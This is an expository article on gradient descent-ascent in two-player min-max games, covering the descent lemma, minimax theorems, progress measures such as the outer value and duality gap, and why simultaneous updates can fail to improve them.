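# Why simultaneous gradient play in max-min games need not improve the game value monotonically, and what can be guaranteed instead

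## Two-player games trained by gradients: the setting and the terms

In a min-max game, one player chooses parameters x to make a number small, and the other chooses parameters y to make the same number large. In gradient play, each player repeatedly computes how the number responds to small changes in its own parameters, then takes a small step, downhill for x and uphill for y. The theory of such games goes back to John von Neumann's work of 1928, and machine learning now uses them widely. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator network learns to produce images that a discriminator network, trained alongside it, cannot tell from real ones. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) casts robust classifier training as a min-max problem, in which an adversary perturbs the classifier's inputs to raise its error. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online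 Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) studies attacker-defender training of language models, in which an attacker searches for prompts that draw out unsafe answers while a defender learns to withstand them.

Training a single model with exact gradients and small enough steps lowers its loss at every step. When two players train against each other, neither a player's payoff nor the payoff it can guarantee itself need improve from one step to the next.

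### One player: the descent lemma

Take a single player with a loss g(x) that runs gradient descent with step size η:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η∇g(xₜ)

The gradient gives the slope at the point the player is about to leave. Any guarantee therefore needs a limit on how fast the slope can change along the way, and smoothness is that limit. A function is ℓ-smooth if

‖∇g(x) − ∇g(x′)‖ ≤ ℓ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

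A twice-differentiable function of one variable is ℓ-smooth if its second derivative stays between −ℓ and ℓ. The function x² has second derivative 2 everywhere, so it is 2-smooth. It is also 10-smooth, and *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) uses this looser constant. The only drawback of a loose constant is slower progress, because the safe step size shrinks as ℓ grows.

Smoothness puts a quadratic ceiling over the function:

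g(x′) ≤ g(x) + ⟨∇g(x), x′ − x⟩ + (ℓ/2)‖x′ − x‖²

Now let x′ be the point that gradient descent reaches from x. The displacement is −η∇g(x), so the middle term becomes −η‖∇g(x)‖² and the last becomes (ℓη²/2)‖∇g(x)‖². Together:

g(xₜ₊₁) ≤ g(xₜ) − η(1 − ℓη/2)‖∇g(xₜ)‖²

The gain grows with η and the possible error with η², so small steps win. If η ≤ 1/ℓ, the bracket is at least one half, and

g(xₜ₊₁) ≤ g(xₜ) − (η/2)‖∇g(xₜ)‖².

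This is the descent lemma, which Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) prove in the same way in *Mathematics of Data Science*. For the loss x², a step multiplies x by 1 − 2η, so η = 1/4 halves x and η = 1/2 reaches the minimum in one step. At η = 1, which is 2/ℓ and makes the bracket zero, the player jumps between x and −x forever at constant loss. Any larger η makes the iterates diverge.

The proof never uses convexity, and the lemma yields a good deal. Gradient descent cannot cycle, since every step from a point with a nonzero gradient strictly lowers the loss and the player can never come back to a loss it has left behind. The loss also supplies a stopping rule: a step that lowers it by only δ proves that the squared gradient norm was at most 2δ/η. And adding up the inequality over t steps makes the intermediate losses cancel (the sum "telescopes"), which leaves

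(η/2)·(‖∇g(x₀)‖² + … + ‖∇g(xₜ₋₁)‖²) ≤ g(x₀) − g(xₜ) ≤ g(x₀) − g*,

where g* is the lowest value the loss can approach. At least one of the t points visited must then have a squared gradient norm of at most 2(g(x₀) − g*)/(ηt). With η = 1/2 and a starting loss 1 above g*, 400 steps are enough to guarantee a gradient norm of 0.1 or less somewhere along the way.

A small gradient does not guarantee that a function's value is close to its infimum. Bandeira and colleagues give the example ε·log(1 + eˣ), whose slope is below ε everywhere, even where its value is far above the infimum. They also point out that the lemma needs the exact gradient. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a sample of the data, so it can raise the loss even with a tiny step. Noise alone can therefore make a training curve jagged, but a second player causes a separate problem that occurs even with exact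 gradients.

### Two players: the zero-sum game and the minimax theorem

With two players, the loss becomes a payoff f(x,y) that depends on both. The minimiser loses f and the maximiser gains it, so the game is zero-sum. In practice, games are often not zero-sum. Grosse (2022), in *Differentiable Games*, notes that the generator in a typical GAN trains on a modified loss that breaks the zero-sum property, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that attackers and defenders of language models do not have perfectly opposed objectives. Most of the theory covers the exact zero-sum case.

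Who commits first matters. In min over x of max over y, the minimiser fixes x and the maximiser answers it. In max over y of min over x, the maximiser fixes y and the minimiser answers. Answering is never a disadvantage:

max_y min_x f(x,y) ≤ min_x max_y f(x,y)

To prove it, take any pair (x,y). The payoff f(x,y) is at least the lowest value the minimiser can reach against y, and at most the highest value the maximiser can reach against x. Since this is true for every pair, each of these lower bounds is at most each of the upper bounds, so the largest lower bound cannot exceed the smallest upper bound.

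The gap can be nonzero. Let f(x,y) = (x − y)², where the minimiser chooses x and the maximiser chooses y, both between 0 and 1. If the maximiser commits first, the minimiser copies its choice and the payoff is 0. If the minimiser commits first, its best choice is x = 1/2, and the maximiser then gets 1/4 by choosing y = 0 or y = 1.

Some papers pose max-min problems and others min-max ones, but a change of sign translates between them:

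max_y min_x f(x,y) = −min_y max_x (−f(x,y))

The player who was raising f is now lowering −f, so the results for a minimiser apply to it unchanged. The sign change does not change the order of commitment, since y comes first on both sides, and therefore does not narrow the gap between the two orders.

Showing that the two orders of play give the same value takes a minimax theorem. *On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) restates von Neumann's, which shows this for payoffs that are bilinear (linear in x for fixed y and in y for fixed x) when each player chooses from a finite-dimensional simplex, such as the set of probability distributions over a finite list of actions. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and we can set the payoff to −1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ. If the players can only choose heads or tails, whoever moves second wins, so the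 payoff is 0 if the minimiser commits first and −1 if the maximiser does. If they can commit to probabilities instead, either player can make the expected payoff −1/2 by flipping a fair coin, whatever the opponent does, so the order no longer matters.

Sion extended the result beyond bilinear payoffs. The choice sets have to be convex and compact (closed and bounded, in finite dimensions), though a corollary needs only one of them to be compact. The payoff has to be quasi-convex in x, so that for every level c the points x with f(x,y) ≤ c form a convex set, and quasi-concave in y, so that the points y with f(x,y) ≥ c do too. It also has to satisfy a weak form of continuity in each variable. This condition can't be dropped, because Sion gives a discontinuous payoff on the unit square for which one order yields 0 and the other 1. Every continuous convex-concave payoff, meaning one that is convex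 in x for every y and concave in y for every x, meets the conditions on f. Payoffs built from neural networks generally do not, and for them the two orders can give different values, as they did for (x − y)².

A saddle point is a pair (x*, y*) from which neither player gains by moving alone:

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for all x and y

Economists call a saddle point a Nash equilibrium of the game, and its payoff is the game value v*. If a game has several saddle points, they all have the same payoff. For two saddle points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), f(x₁, y₁) ≤ f(x₂, y₁) ≤ f(x₂, y₂), and swapping the labels gives the reverse inequality. The game f(x,y) = xy on the whole plane has its saddle point at (0, 0) and v* = 0 even though neither choice set is compact, which shows that Sion's conditions, though sufficient, are not necessary.

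The game itself determines the game value, so no training step changes it. "Improving the game value" through training must therefore mean improving another quantity, such as the outer value Φ(x) = max_y f(x,y), which is the worst payoff the minimiser can get if it plays x.

### Three ways to take turns

In simultaneous gradient descent-ascent (simultaneous GDA), both players compute their gradients at the same current pair and then move:

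xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηₓ∇ₓf(xₜ, yₜ)
yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + ηᵧ∇ᵧf(xₜ, yₜ)

Here ∇ₓ and ∇ᵧ are the gradients in x and in y alone, and ηₓ and ηᵧ are the two step sizes. Alternating GDA changes one subscript. The maximiser waits for the minimiser's move and computes its gradient at the new x:

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + ηᵧ∇ᵧf(xₜ₊₁, yₜ)

Lee, Cho and Yun (2024) recall in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* that on f(x,y) = xy, simultaneous GDA diverges, while alternating GDA stays bounded but does not converge. They add that alternation is the more natural choice in practical training, but most analyses of faster methods assume simultaneous updates because the mathematics is simpler.

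Nested training goes further by holding x fixed while the maximiser improves y. In *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* (Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019), the maximiser takes K ascent steps against the fixed xₜ, then the minimiser takes one descent step using the gradient at the updated y. With K = 1, this is alternating GDA with the maximiser going first. At the other extreme, *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) studies gradient descent with a "max-oracle", an idealised subroutine that, for any x, returns a y whose value is within a small error of the maximum.

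For example, the schemes give different results after one round on f(x,y) = xy − y²/2, starting from x = 1 and y = 0.5 with both step sizes set to 0.2.

| Scheme | x after one round | y after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| Alternating | 0.900 | 0.580 |
| Nested, 10 ascent steps | 0.811 | 0.946 |

In this game, the maximiser's best reply to x, written y*(x), is y = x, so the outer value is Φ(x) = x²/2, which has slope 1 at the start. Simultaneous and alternating GDA update x using a slope of only 0.5, because y is still halfway to its best reply. Nested training uses a slope of 0.946, which is close to the true one. This is why Lin, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, describe nested methods as inexact gradient descent on Φ. Nested training nearly restores the one-player situation, but it needs many ascent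 steps for every descent step.

Giving y a longer step is another way to help it keep up with the minimiser, and it takes less computation. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, 2026) writes the ascent step as η and the descent step as η/ρ, where the timescale ratio ρ is the maximiser's step size divided by the minimiser's.

### How curved the inner problem is

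How fast y can catch up depends on the shape of f in y. Strong concavity is the most convenient shape. A function is μ-strongly convex, for some μ > 0, if it lies above a quadratic bowl at every point:

g(x′) ≥ g(x) + ⟨∇g(x), x′ − x⟩ + (μ/2)‖x′ − x‖²

A function is μ-strongly concave if its negative is μ-strongly convex. For a twice-differentiable function of one variable, this means the second derivative is at most −μ everywhere, so −y² is 2-strongly concave. The function −y⁴ and straight lines are concave but not strongly concave, because the second derivative of −y⁴ is zero at y = 0 and that of a straight line is zero everywhere. If f is strongly concave in y for every x and y is unconstrained, the best reply y*(x) exists and is unique.

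The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition asks for less. For a loss g with minimum g*, it requires

½‖∇g(x)‖² ≥ μ(g(x) − g*) for all x.

The condition requires the squared gradient norm to be at least a constant multiple of the gap between the loss and its minimum. If the gradient is zero, the gap must be zero too, so every stationary point is a global minimum. For the inner player of a game, the same condition is ½‖∇ᵧf(x,y)‖² ≥ μ(Φ(x) − f(x,y)).

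Strong convexity implies the PL condition with the same μ. For x², both hold with μ = 2. The converse is false, because a function can satisfy the PL condition and still have many minimisers or be non-convex. The function that equals zero on the interval from −1 to 1 and (|x| − 1)² outside it satisfies the condition with μ = 2, though every point in the interval is a minimiser. *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) gives the example x² + 3sin²(x), which has a single minimum and satisfies the condition with μ = 1/32 but is not convex. The function x⁴ fails the condition for every μ, since its squared slope shrinks like x⁶ near zero and falls below any fixed multiple of x⁴.

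The PL condition turns the descent lemma into a rate. With η = 1/ℓ, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇g‖²/(2ℓ), which the condition makes at least (μ/ℓ)(g − g*). Hence

g(xₜ₊₁) − g* ≤ (1 − μ/ℓ)(g(xₜ) − g*).

The ratio κ = ℓ/μ is the condition number, and each step removes at least a fraction 1/κ of the remaining excess. At κ = 10, seven steps are enough to halve the excess. The second derivative of x² + 3sin²(x) reaches 8, so ℓ = 8. With μ = 1/32, this gives κ = 256, and 178 steps are guaranteed to halve the excess.

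Whether neural networks satisfy the PL condition depends on the network. Karimi and colleagues note that typical deep feed-forward networks do not, because they have stationary points that are not optimal. Nouiehed and colleagues cite later proofs that the condition holds for over-parameterised deep networks, which have far more parameters than they need to fit the data. The condition is therefore a substantive assumption about the inner player, though Ha describes it as among the weakest in active study.

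In a game, κ also measures how far the maximiser's best reply moves when x changes. Take f(x,y) = xy − (μ/2)y² with μ no larger than 1. The best reply is y*(x) = x/μ, the smoothness constant is 1, and κ = 1/μ. With μ = 0.01, a shift of 0.1 in x moves the best reply by 10. Weak curvature therefore both slows the maximiser's ascent and makes its best reply more sensitive to x.

Smoothness also has to cover more in a game than in one-player training, because a player's gradient changes when either player moves. Lee and colleagues therefore split the smoothness constant into Lₓ and Lᵧ, which bound the effect of each player's own moves on its gradient, and Lₓᵧ, which bounds the effect of the other player's moves. For f(x,y) = xy, Lₓ and Lᵧ are zero and Lₓᵧ is 1. The function is linear in each player's own variable, so if the opponent stood still, a gradient step of any length could not hurt the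 player taking it. Each player's gradient changes only when the opponent moves, and the one-player descent lemma has no term for that change.

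## What could count as improvement

Six quantities could measure progress in place of the fixed game value v*, and the same change can improve some of them but not others.

Improvement could be measured by the payoff f(x,y) itself or by the outer value Φ(x) = max_y f(x,y). The maximiser's counterpart to the outer value is ψ(y) = min_x f(x,y), the least it can receive if it plays y. The duality gap, Φ(x) − ψ(y), is a third possible measure. Two others are the distance from (x,y) to the nearest saddle point and the norm of the joint gradient, √(‖∇ₓf‖² + ‖∇ᵧf‖²).

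| Measure | Direction of progress | Computable during training? | What its zero or optimum marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff f(x,y) | Down for the minimiser, up for the maximiser | Yes | Nothing by itself |
| Outer value Φ(x) | Down; only the minimiser affects it | Only by solving for the best reply to x | Minimum: the best x to commit to |
| Guaranteed value ψ(y) | Up; only the maximiser affects it | Only by solving for the best reply to y | Maximum: the best y to commit to |
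| Duality gap | Down | Only by solving both problems | Zero: a saddle point |
| Distance to a saddle point | Down | No, unless the saddle point is known | Zero: a saddle point |
| Joint gradient norm | Down | Yes | Zero: a stationary pair, which is a saddle point if f is convex-concave |

### What each measure tells the trainer

Tracking the payoff takes no extra computation, but the players pull it in opposite directions, so neither a rise nor a fall is progress for the pair. *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2018) explains that loss curves in GAN training oscillate and do not show whether the model is improving, because each player can undo the other's progress. A payoff equal to v* does not prove success either. For f(x,y) = xy, the payoff equals v* = 0 everywhere on both axes, including at (1, 0), which is one unit from the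 only saddle point.

The outer value Φ(x) = max_y f(x,y) does not depend on the current opponent. It matters most when only one player is kept after training. In robust classification, as Lin and colleagues point out, practitioners usually want the classifier x, not the adversarial noise y. Φ is hard to evaluate because it requires a full maximisation over y. Stopping the maximisation early can underestimate Φ(x) but never overestimate it, since f(x,y) ≤ Φ(x) for every y. A weak adversary therefore makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

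The duality gap judges both players at once. If the game has a saddle point, the gap splits into two shortfalls, neither of which can be negative:

Φ(x) − ψ(y) = (Φ(x) − v*) + (v* − ψ(y))

The inequalities ψ(y) ≤ f(x,y) ≤ Φ(x) hold even if the game has no saddle point, so the gap is never negative. If the gap is zero, all three values are equal, so x and y are best replies to each other and (x,y) is a saddle point. Conversely, the definition of a saddle point implies that the gap there is zero.

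If the game has no saddle point, the gap never reaches zero. For (x − y)² with x and y both between 0 and 1, the smallest possible gap is 1/4. The gap can also be infinite, as it is for xy on the whole plane, where Φ(x) is infinite unless x = 0. *On the Infimal Sub-differential Size of Primal-Dual Hybrid Gradient Method and Beyond* (Lu and Yang, 2022) reports the same problem in linear programming, where the points an algorithm visits usually violate the constraints until the end of the run, so the gap is often infinite until then.

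To estimate the gap for a GAN, Grnarova and colleagues train a copy of the current discriminator against the frozen generator for a fixed number of steps, then do the same with the roles reversed. They use separate data for training the GAN, finding the worst-case opponents and computing the gap. On toy data, the estimate went to zero in stable runs and was large and oscillated in unstable ones. The estimate did not always fall monotonically.

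They also compared four GAN variants on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. For the one variant without regularisation, the estimated outer value had a correlation of 0.88 with FID, a standard image-quality score, but the gap had a correlation of only 0.32. They suspect that the generator was improving while the discriminator got worse. The outer value would reflect only the generator's improvement, whereas the gap adds the two players' shortfalls.

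If the current pair is stationary, both copies start with a zero gradient and do not move, so the estimated gap is zero whether or not the pair is a saddle point. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) argues that auxiliary training can get stuck in this way, and that the estimate then fails to distinguish convergence from mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output. This does not always happen. When Grnarova and colleagues trained a generator that collapsed to a single handwritten digit, the estimated gap settled clearly above zero. Picking the worst opponent from saved snapshots avoids the extra training, but the worst opponent may never have appeared during the run.

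Distance to a saddle point is mostly useful in proofs, since computing it requires knowing the solution. The joint gradient norm is more practical because both players compute their gradients anyway, but a small norm does not guarantee that a solution is nearby. For f(x,y) = 0.01xy, the norm at (1, 1) is about 0.014, although the saddle point is 1.41 away.

With constraints, the gradient norm can be nonzero even at a saddle point. If f(x,y) = x − y and both players choose from [−1, 1], the saddle point is (−1, −1), but the gradient norm is √2 everywhere. Nouiehed and colleagues therefore measure how much each player could gain, to first order, by moving at most one unit without leaving its choice set. This measure is zero at (−1, −1) because neither player can gain there. In linear programming, the usual check is the KKT residual, which measures how much a candidate solution violates the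 constraints and the other optimality conditions. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (Lu and Yang, 2025) treats a relative residual of 10⁻⁴ as moderate accuracy and 10⁻⁸ as high accuracy in its solver tests.

### The six measures on one small game

Take f(x,y) = xy with both players restricted to [−1, 1]. The maximiser's best reply is y = 1 if x is positive and y = −1 if x is negative, so Φ(x) = |x|. Similarly, ψ(y) = −|y|, so the duality gap is |x| + |y|. The gradient in x is y and the gradient in y is x, so the joint gradient norm is √(x² + y²), which in this game happens to equal the distance to the saddle point.

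| Measure | At (0.5, 0) | At (0.5, −0.5) | At the saddle point (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Outer value Φ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Guaranteed value ψ | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Duality gap | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance to the saddle point | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Joint gradient norm | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |

At (0.5, 0) the payoff equals v*, but the minimiser would lose 0.5 if the maximiser switched to y = 1. At (0.5, −0.5) the payoff is −0.25, which is better for the minimiser than v*. However, x is the same, so Φ is unchanged. The payoff dropped only because the maximiser chose a worse y, and the minimiser would lose this gain as soon as the maximiser corrected its mistake.

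### The envelope theorem

The minimiser would like to run gradient descent on Φ. The envelope theorem, also known as Danskin's theorem, gives the gradient it needs. Suppose that f is continuously differentiable, that the maximiser chooses from a fixed compact set, and that x has exactly one best reply y*(x). Then Φ is differentiable at x, and

∇Φ(x) = ∇ₓf(x, y*(x)).

The formula has no term for the movement of the best reply as x changes. When y*(x) is differentiable and lies in the interior of the choice set, the chain rule explains why. Changing x affects Φ directly through f and indirectly through y*(x), but the indirect effect is proportional to ∇ᵧf at the best reply, which is zero because the best reply is an interior maximum.

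The maximiser's choice set must not depend on x. *Gradient Descent Ascent in Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2022) gives an example in which it does. The payoff is x² + y + 1, both variables lie in [−1, 1], and the maximiser must also keep x + y ≤ 1. At x = 0, the best reply is y = 1 and the payoff is 2. The payoff's gradient in x is zero there, so gradient descent leaves x unchanged. Moving to x = 1/2 would force y down to 1/2 and reduce the payoff to 1.75, but the gradient does not account for how x restricts the maximiser's choices.

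When the theorem does apply, the catch is where it evaluates the gradient. The formula uses y*(x), whereas a minimiser in simultaneous GDA uses the current y. If f is ℓ-smooth, the error is at most

‖∇ₓf(x,y) − ∇Φ(x)‖ ≤ ℓ‖y − y*(x)‖.

The distance on the right is the tracking error, or how far the maximiser is from its best reply. In the earlier game xy − y²/2 at x = 1, when the maximiser was halfway to its best reply, the minimiser's gradient was half the true slope. Larger errors do more harm. At y = 0 the gradient is zero, so the minimiser stays where it is, and at y = −0.5 the gradient has the wrong sign. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that in robust training, too, a suboptimal solution to the inner problem can give the outer player a useless or even zero direction.

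If the tracking error were always zero, simultaneous play would be ordinary gradient descent on Φ, and the descent lemma would apply. Lin and colleagues show that if f is also μ-strongly concave in y, then Φ is smooth with constant ℓ(1 + κ). To see why when y is unconstrained, suppose x moves by a distance d. The gradient in y at the old best reply was zero and is now at most ℓd in size. By strong concavity, its size is at least μ times the distance to the new best reply, so the best reply has moved by at most κd. The gradient of Φ therefore changes by at most ℓd from the move in x and ℓκd from the move in the best reply. With a step size of at most 1/(ℓ(1 + κ)), exact gradient descent on Φ would never raise it. Simultaneous play lacks this guarantee only because of the tracking error, so a proof that Φ improves has to keep that error small or account for its effect on Φ.

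With several best replies, Φ can have a kink. For xy on the square, Φ(x) = |x| has no slope at x = 0, where every y is a best reply. The version of the theorem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states that if f is convex in x, the subgradients of Φ (the generalised slopes at a kink) are the gradients at all the best replies together with their weighted averages. Nouiehed and colleagues prove that the simple formula still holds with multiple best replies if the inner problem satisfies the PL condition. Without such a condition, following the gradient at a single best reply can raise Φ whatever the learning rate, as a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* shows.

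### Two meanings of "monotone"

Monotone improvement means that a chosen measure gets no worse at any step. It is a property of an algorithm, a game and a measure taken together. Papers on min-max problems also speak of monotone operators, which are something else. Write z for the pair (x,y) and collect the two gradients into one field, with the sign flipped for the maximiser:

F(z) = (∇ₓf(x,y), −∇ᵧf(x,y))

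Both players then move in the direction −F. The field is a monotone operator if

⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ 0 for all z and z′.

For a single player with one parameter, this condition means the slope of the loss never decreases as the parameter grows, so the loss is convex. Every differentiable two-player convex-concave game has a monotone field.

If z′ is a saddle point z* at which F is zero, the inequality becomes ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0. The direction of play therefore never points away from the saddle point, though it may be perpendicular to the line towards it. Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026) discuss this weaker inequality, known as the Minty condition, as a separate assumption in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*.

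In the game xy, the field is (y, −x) and the inner product is zero for every pair of points, so the operator is monotone. Yet the players always move at right angles to the direction of the saddle point, and simultaneous GDA diverges. A monotone operator is not necessary for improvement either. The one-player loss x² + 3sin²(x) is not convex, so its gradient is not monotone, but gradient descent with small enough steps lowers the loss every time.

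Monotone improvement is still possible in two-player games with a suitable algorithm and measure. Lu and Yang (2022) study the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, in which the second player responds to an extrapolation of the first player's move. They prove that a measure similar to the gradient norm never increases at any step on convex-concave problems whose players interact through a bilinear term. The duality gap and the distance to the solution often oscillate in the same runs.

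### Stationary pairs, minimisers of Φ and saddle points

A stationary pair is a pair at which both partial gradients are zero. In an unconstrained convex-concave game, every stationary pair is a saddle point, because convexity makes x a best reply to y and concavity makes y a best reply to x. The x of any saddle point also minimises Φ. If f is not convex-concave, a stationary pair need not be a saddle point, and its x need not minimise Φ.

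Nouiehed and colleagues give the game −x² + y² + 4xy, with x in [−1, 1] and y in [−2, 2]. Its only stationary pair is (0, 0), where the minimiser is at the top of −x² and the maximiser is at the bottom of y². The gradient norm and the payoff are both zero there, but the maximiser could get 4 by moving to either end of its range, so Φ(0) = 4. Dong and colleagues construct a regression game in which an adversary controls a label and a stationary pair has a payoff of 0 but an outer value of 12.5. A vanishing gradient is therefore a poor guide to the worst case, even though finding approximately stationary pairs remains a standard goal for games without convexity.

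Conversely, an x can be optimal for Φ but belong to no saddle point. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* uses the example −x² + 5xy − y² on the whole plane. The best reply to x is y = 5x/2, which gives Φ(x) = 5.25x², so x = 0 is optimal for Φ. The best reply to x = 0 is y = 0, and (0, 0) is the only stationary pair. But with y held at 0 the payoff is −x², so the minimiser gains by moving away from x = 0 and the pair is not a saddle point. The duality gap cannot measure improvement here because ψ(y) = −∞ for every y.

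The paper argues that training problems such as robust classification have a natural order, with the classifier chosen first and the attack second. The appropriate solution is therefore a global minimax point, where x minimises Φ and y is a best reply to x. Such a point exists if f is continuous and the choice sets are compact, but a saddle point may not. The game sin(x + y), for example, has no saddle point. Whatever one player chooses, the other can make the payoff 1 or −1, so Φ is 1, ψ is −1 and the gap is 2 everywhere.

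A global minimax point need not be stationary. In another of the paper's examples, 0.2xy − cos(y), let y range over [−2π, 2π]. At x = 0 the maximiser has two best replies, π and −π. Moving x slightly in either direction raises the payoff from one of them, so Φ has a kink and its minimum at x = 0. But the gradient in x at (0, π) is 0.2π, not zero. If y stayed at π, the minimiser would gain by lowering x, but doing so raises Φ because the maximiser would switch to −π.

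Finding a global minimax point is NP-hard in general, so the paper proposes a local version. A pair (x, y) is a local minimax point if y is a local maximum for the given x, and x is a local minimum of the best value the maximiser can reach by moving a short distance from y, however short that distance is. Every local saddle point is a local minimax point, and every unconstrained local minimax point is a stationary pair. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) finds that local and global minimax points are in some sense equivalent in quadratic games, and the pair (0, 0) in −x² + 5xy − y² is indeed both. In general, a game may have no local minimax point.

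If f is strongly concave in y and y is unconstrained, two of the notions match exactly: x is a stationary point of Φ precisely when (x, y*(x)) is a stationary pair of f. Approximate versions match less well. Combining the envelope theorem with strong concavity gives

‖∇Φ(x)‖ ≤ ‖∇ₓf(x,y)‖ + κ‖∇ᵧf(x,y)‖.

Lin and colleagues require a pair (x, y) to be stationary to within ε/κ before concluding that x is stationary for Φ to within a constant multiple of ε. Conversely, given an approximately stationary x, finding a y to complete the pair takes only about κ log(1/ε) extra gradient steps on y. The factor κ is needed. For f(x,y) = xy − 0.005y², where κ = 100, the joint gradient norm at (0.01, 0) is only 0.01, but the slope of Φ at x = 0.01 is 1.

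## Why a simultaneous step can make things worse

The descent lemma assumes that the loss is smooth, that it stays fixed during the step, and that the player moves along its exact gradient. With an opponent, the loss is still smooth, but one of the other two assumptions fails. If we measure progress by the payoff, each player's loss changes whenever the opponent moves. If we measure it by the outer value Φ, the loss stays fixed, but the minimiser does not follow its exact gradient.

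### The payoff has no preferred direction

Suppose both players use the same step size η and compute their gradients at (x,y), so that x′ = x − η∇ₓf and y′ = y + η∇ᵧf. For a small step, a function changes by roughly the inner product of its gradient with the displacement. The minimiser's move contributes −η‖∇ₓf‖² and the maximiser's contributes +η‖∇ᵧf‖²:

f(x′,y′) − f(x,y) = η(‖∇ᵧf‖² − ‖∇ₓf‖²) + terms of order η²

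With one player, the leading term in the change of the objective is −η‖∇g‖², which is never positive, but with two players its sign depends on which player's gradient is larger, and that can change from one step to the next.

Smaller steps usually fix a rising loss for a single player because, in the descent lemma, only the second-order error can raise the loss. They do not help here because the first-order term can itself raise the payoff. If f is ℓ-smooth, the second-order error is at most (ℓη²/2)(‖∇ₓf‖² + ‖∇ᵧf‖²) in absolute value. If ℓ = 1, the minimiser's gradient has norm 1 and the maximiser's has norm 2, then the first-order term is 3η and the error is at most 2.5η², so the payoff rises for every step size below 1.2. Shrinking η makes the rise smaller, but the first-order term then outweighs the error by a larger factor.

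With unequal step sizes, the leading term becomes ηᵧ‖∇ᵧf‖² − ηₓ‖∇ₓf‖². A trainer could keep this term negative for a while by reducing the maximiser's step size, ηᵧ. But we learn little about x from a payoff that falls because the maximiser is responding badly, as the comparison of (0.5, 0) with (0.5, −0.5) showed.

### The outer value and the wrong gradient

Φ avoids this problem because it depends only on x. Suppose it is L-smooth. Strong concavity in y gives L = ℓ(1 + κ), as above, and Yang, Orvieto and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Single-loop Algorithms for Minimax Optimization without Strong Concavity*, use L = 2κℓ under the weaker PL condition. Write g for ∇ₓf(x,y), the gradient that the minimiser actually follows. The quadratic ceiling over Φ gives

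Φ(x′) ≤ Φ(x) − η⟨∇Φ(x), g⟩ + (Lη²/2)‖g‖²

The inner product is the awkward part, since g may point anywhere. For any two vectors, 2⟨a,b⟩ = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − ‖a − b‖². Substituting this gives

Φ(x′) ≤ Φ(x) − (η/2)‖∇Φ(x)‖² + (η/2)‖∇Φ(x) − g‖² − (η/2)(1 − Lη)‖g‖²

If η ≤ 1/L, the last term is zero or negative, and dropping it leaves the one-step inequality for Φ:

Φ(x′) ≤ Φ(x) − (η/2)‖∇Φ(x)‖² + (η/2)‖∇Φ(x) − ∇ₓf(x,y)‖²

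Without its final term, this is the one-player descent lemma applied to Φ. The final term is the cost of computing the gradient at the current y instead of the best reply. Both terms are proportional to η, so for a given pair (x,y) a smaller step does not change which is larger. (Over many steps, a smaller step for the minimiser alone does help, because it gives y time to catch up.)

The derivation is not specific to games. *PAGE* (2020), which studies one-player training with estimated gradients, starts from a lemma relating the loss before and after a step along any gradient estimate. *Second-Order Information in Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2020) proves that, for small enough steps, the loss falls by at least (η/8)‖∇F‖² − (3η/4)‖∇F − g‖², where F is the loss and g is the gradient estimate. This bound guarantees a decrease only when the gradient error is below about 41% of the true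 gradient's norm. Lin and colleagues derive a version for simultaneous GDA with coefficients η/2 − 2η²κℓ on the gain and η/2 + 2η²κℓ on the error. Both coefficients approach η/2 as η shrinks.

The one-step inequality guarantees that Φ does not rise if the gradient error is no larger than the true gradient. Since the error is at most ℓ times the tracking error, it is enough that

ℓ‖y − y*(x)‖ ≤ ‖∇Φ(x)‖.

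Geometrically, an error vector that is at most as long as the true gradient cannot turn the minimiser's direction by more than a right angle. The condition gets stricter as training approaches a minimum of Φ, because the right-hand side goes to zero. A lag that was harmless early in training can therefore be enough to raise Φ later.

*Worst-case convergence analysis of relatively inexact gradient descent on smooth convex functions* (2025) analyzes a close one-player counterpart. It assumes that the gradient error is at most a fraction δ < 1 of the true gradient's norm, and covers step sizes up to 2/((1 + δ)L). For a quadratic loss, this limit arises because an estimate that is too long by a factor of 1 + δ moves the player too far by the same factor. As δ approaches 1, the limit falls to 1/L, the same limit as in the one-step inequality. A lone player can often reduce δ by using more computation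 to estimate its gradient. In simultaneous play, however, the error depends on the opponent's position, so computing the exact gradient at the current pair does not reduce it.

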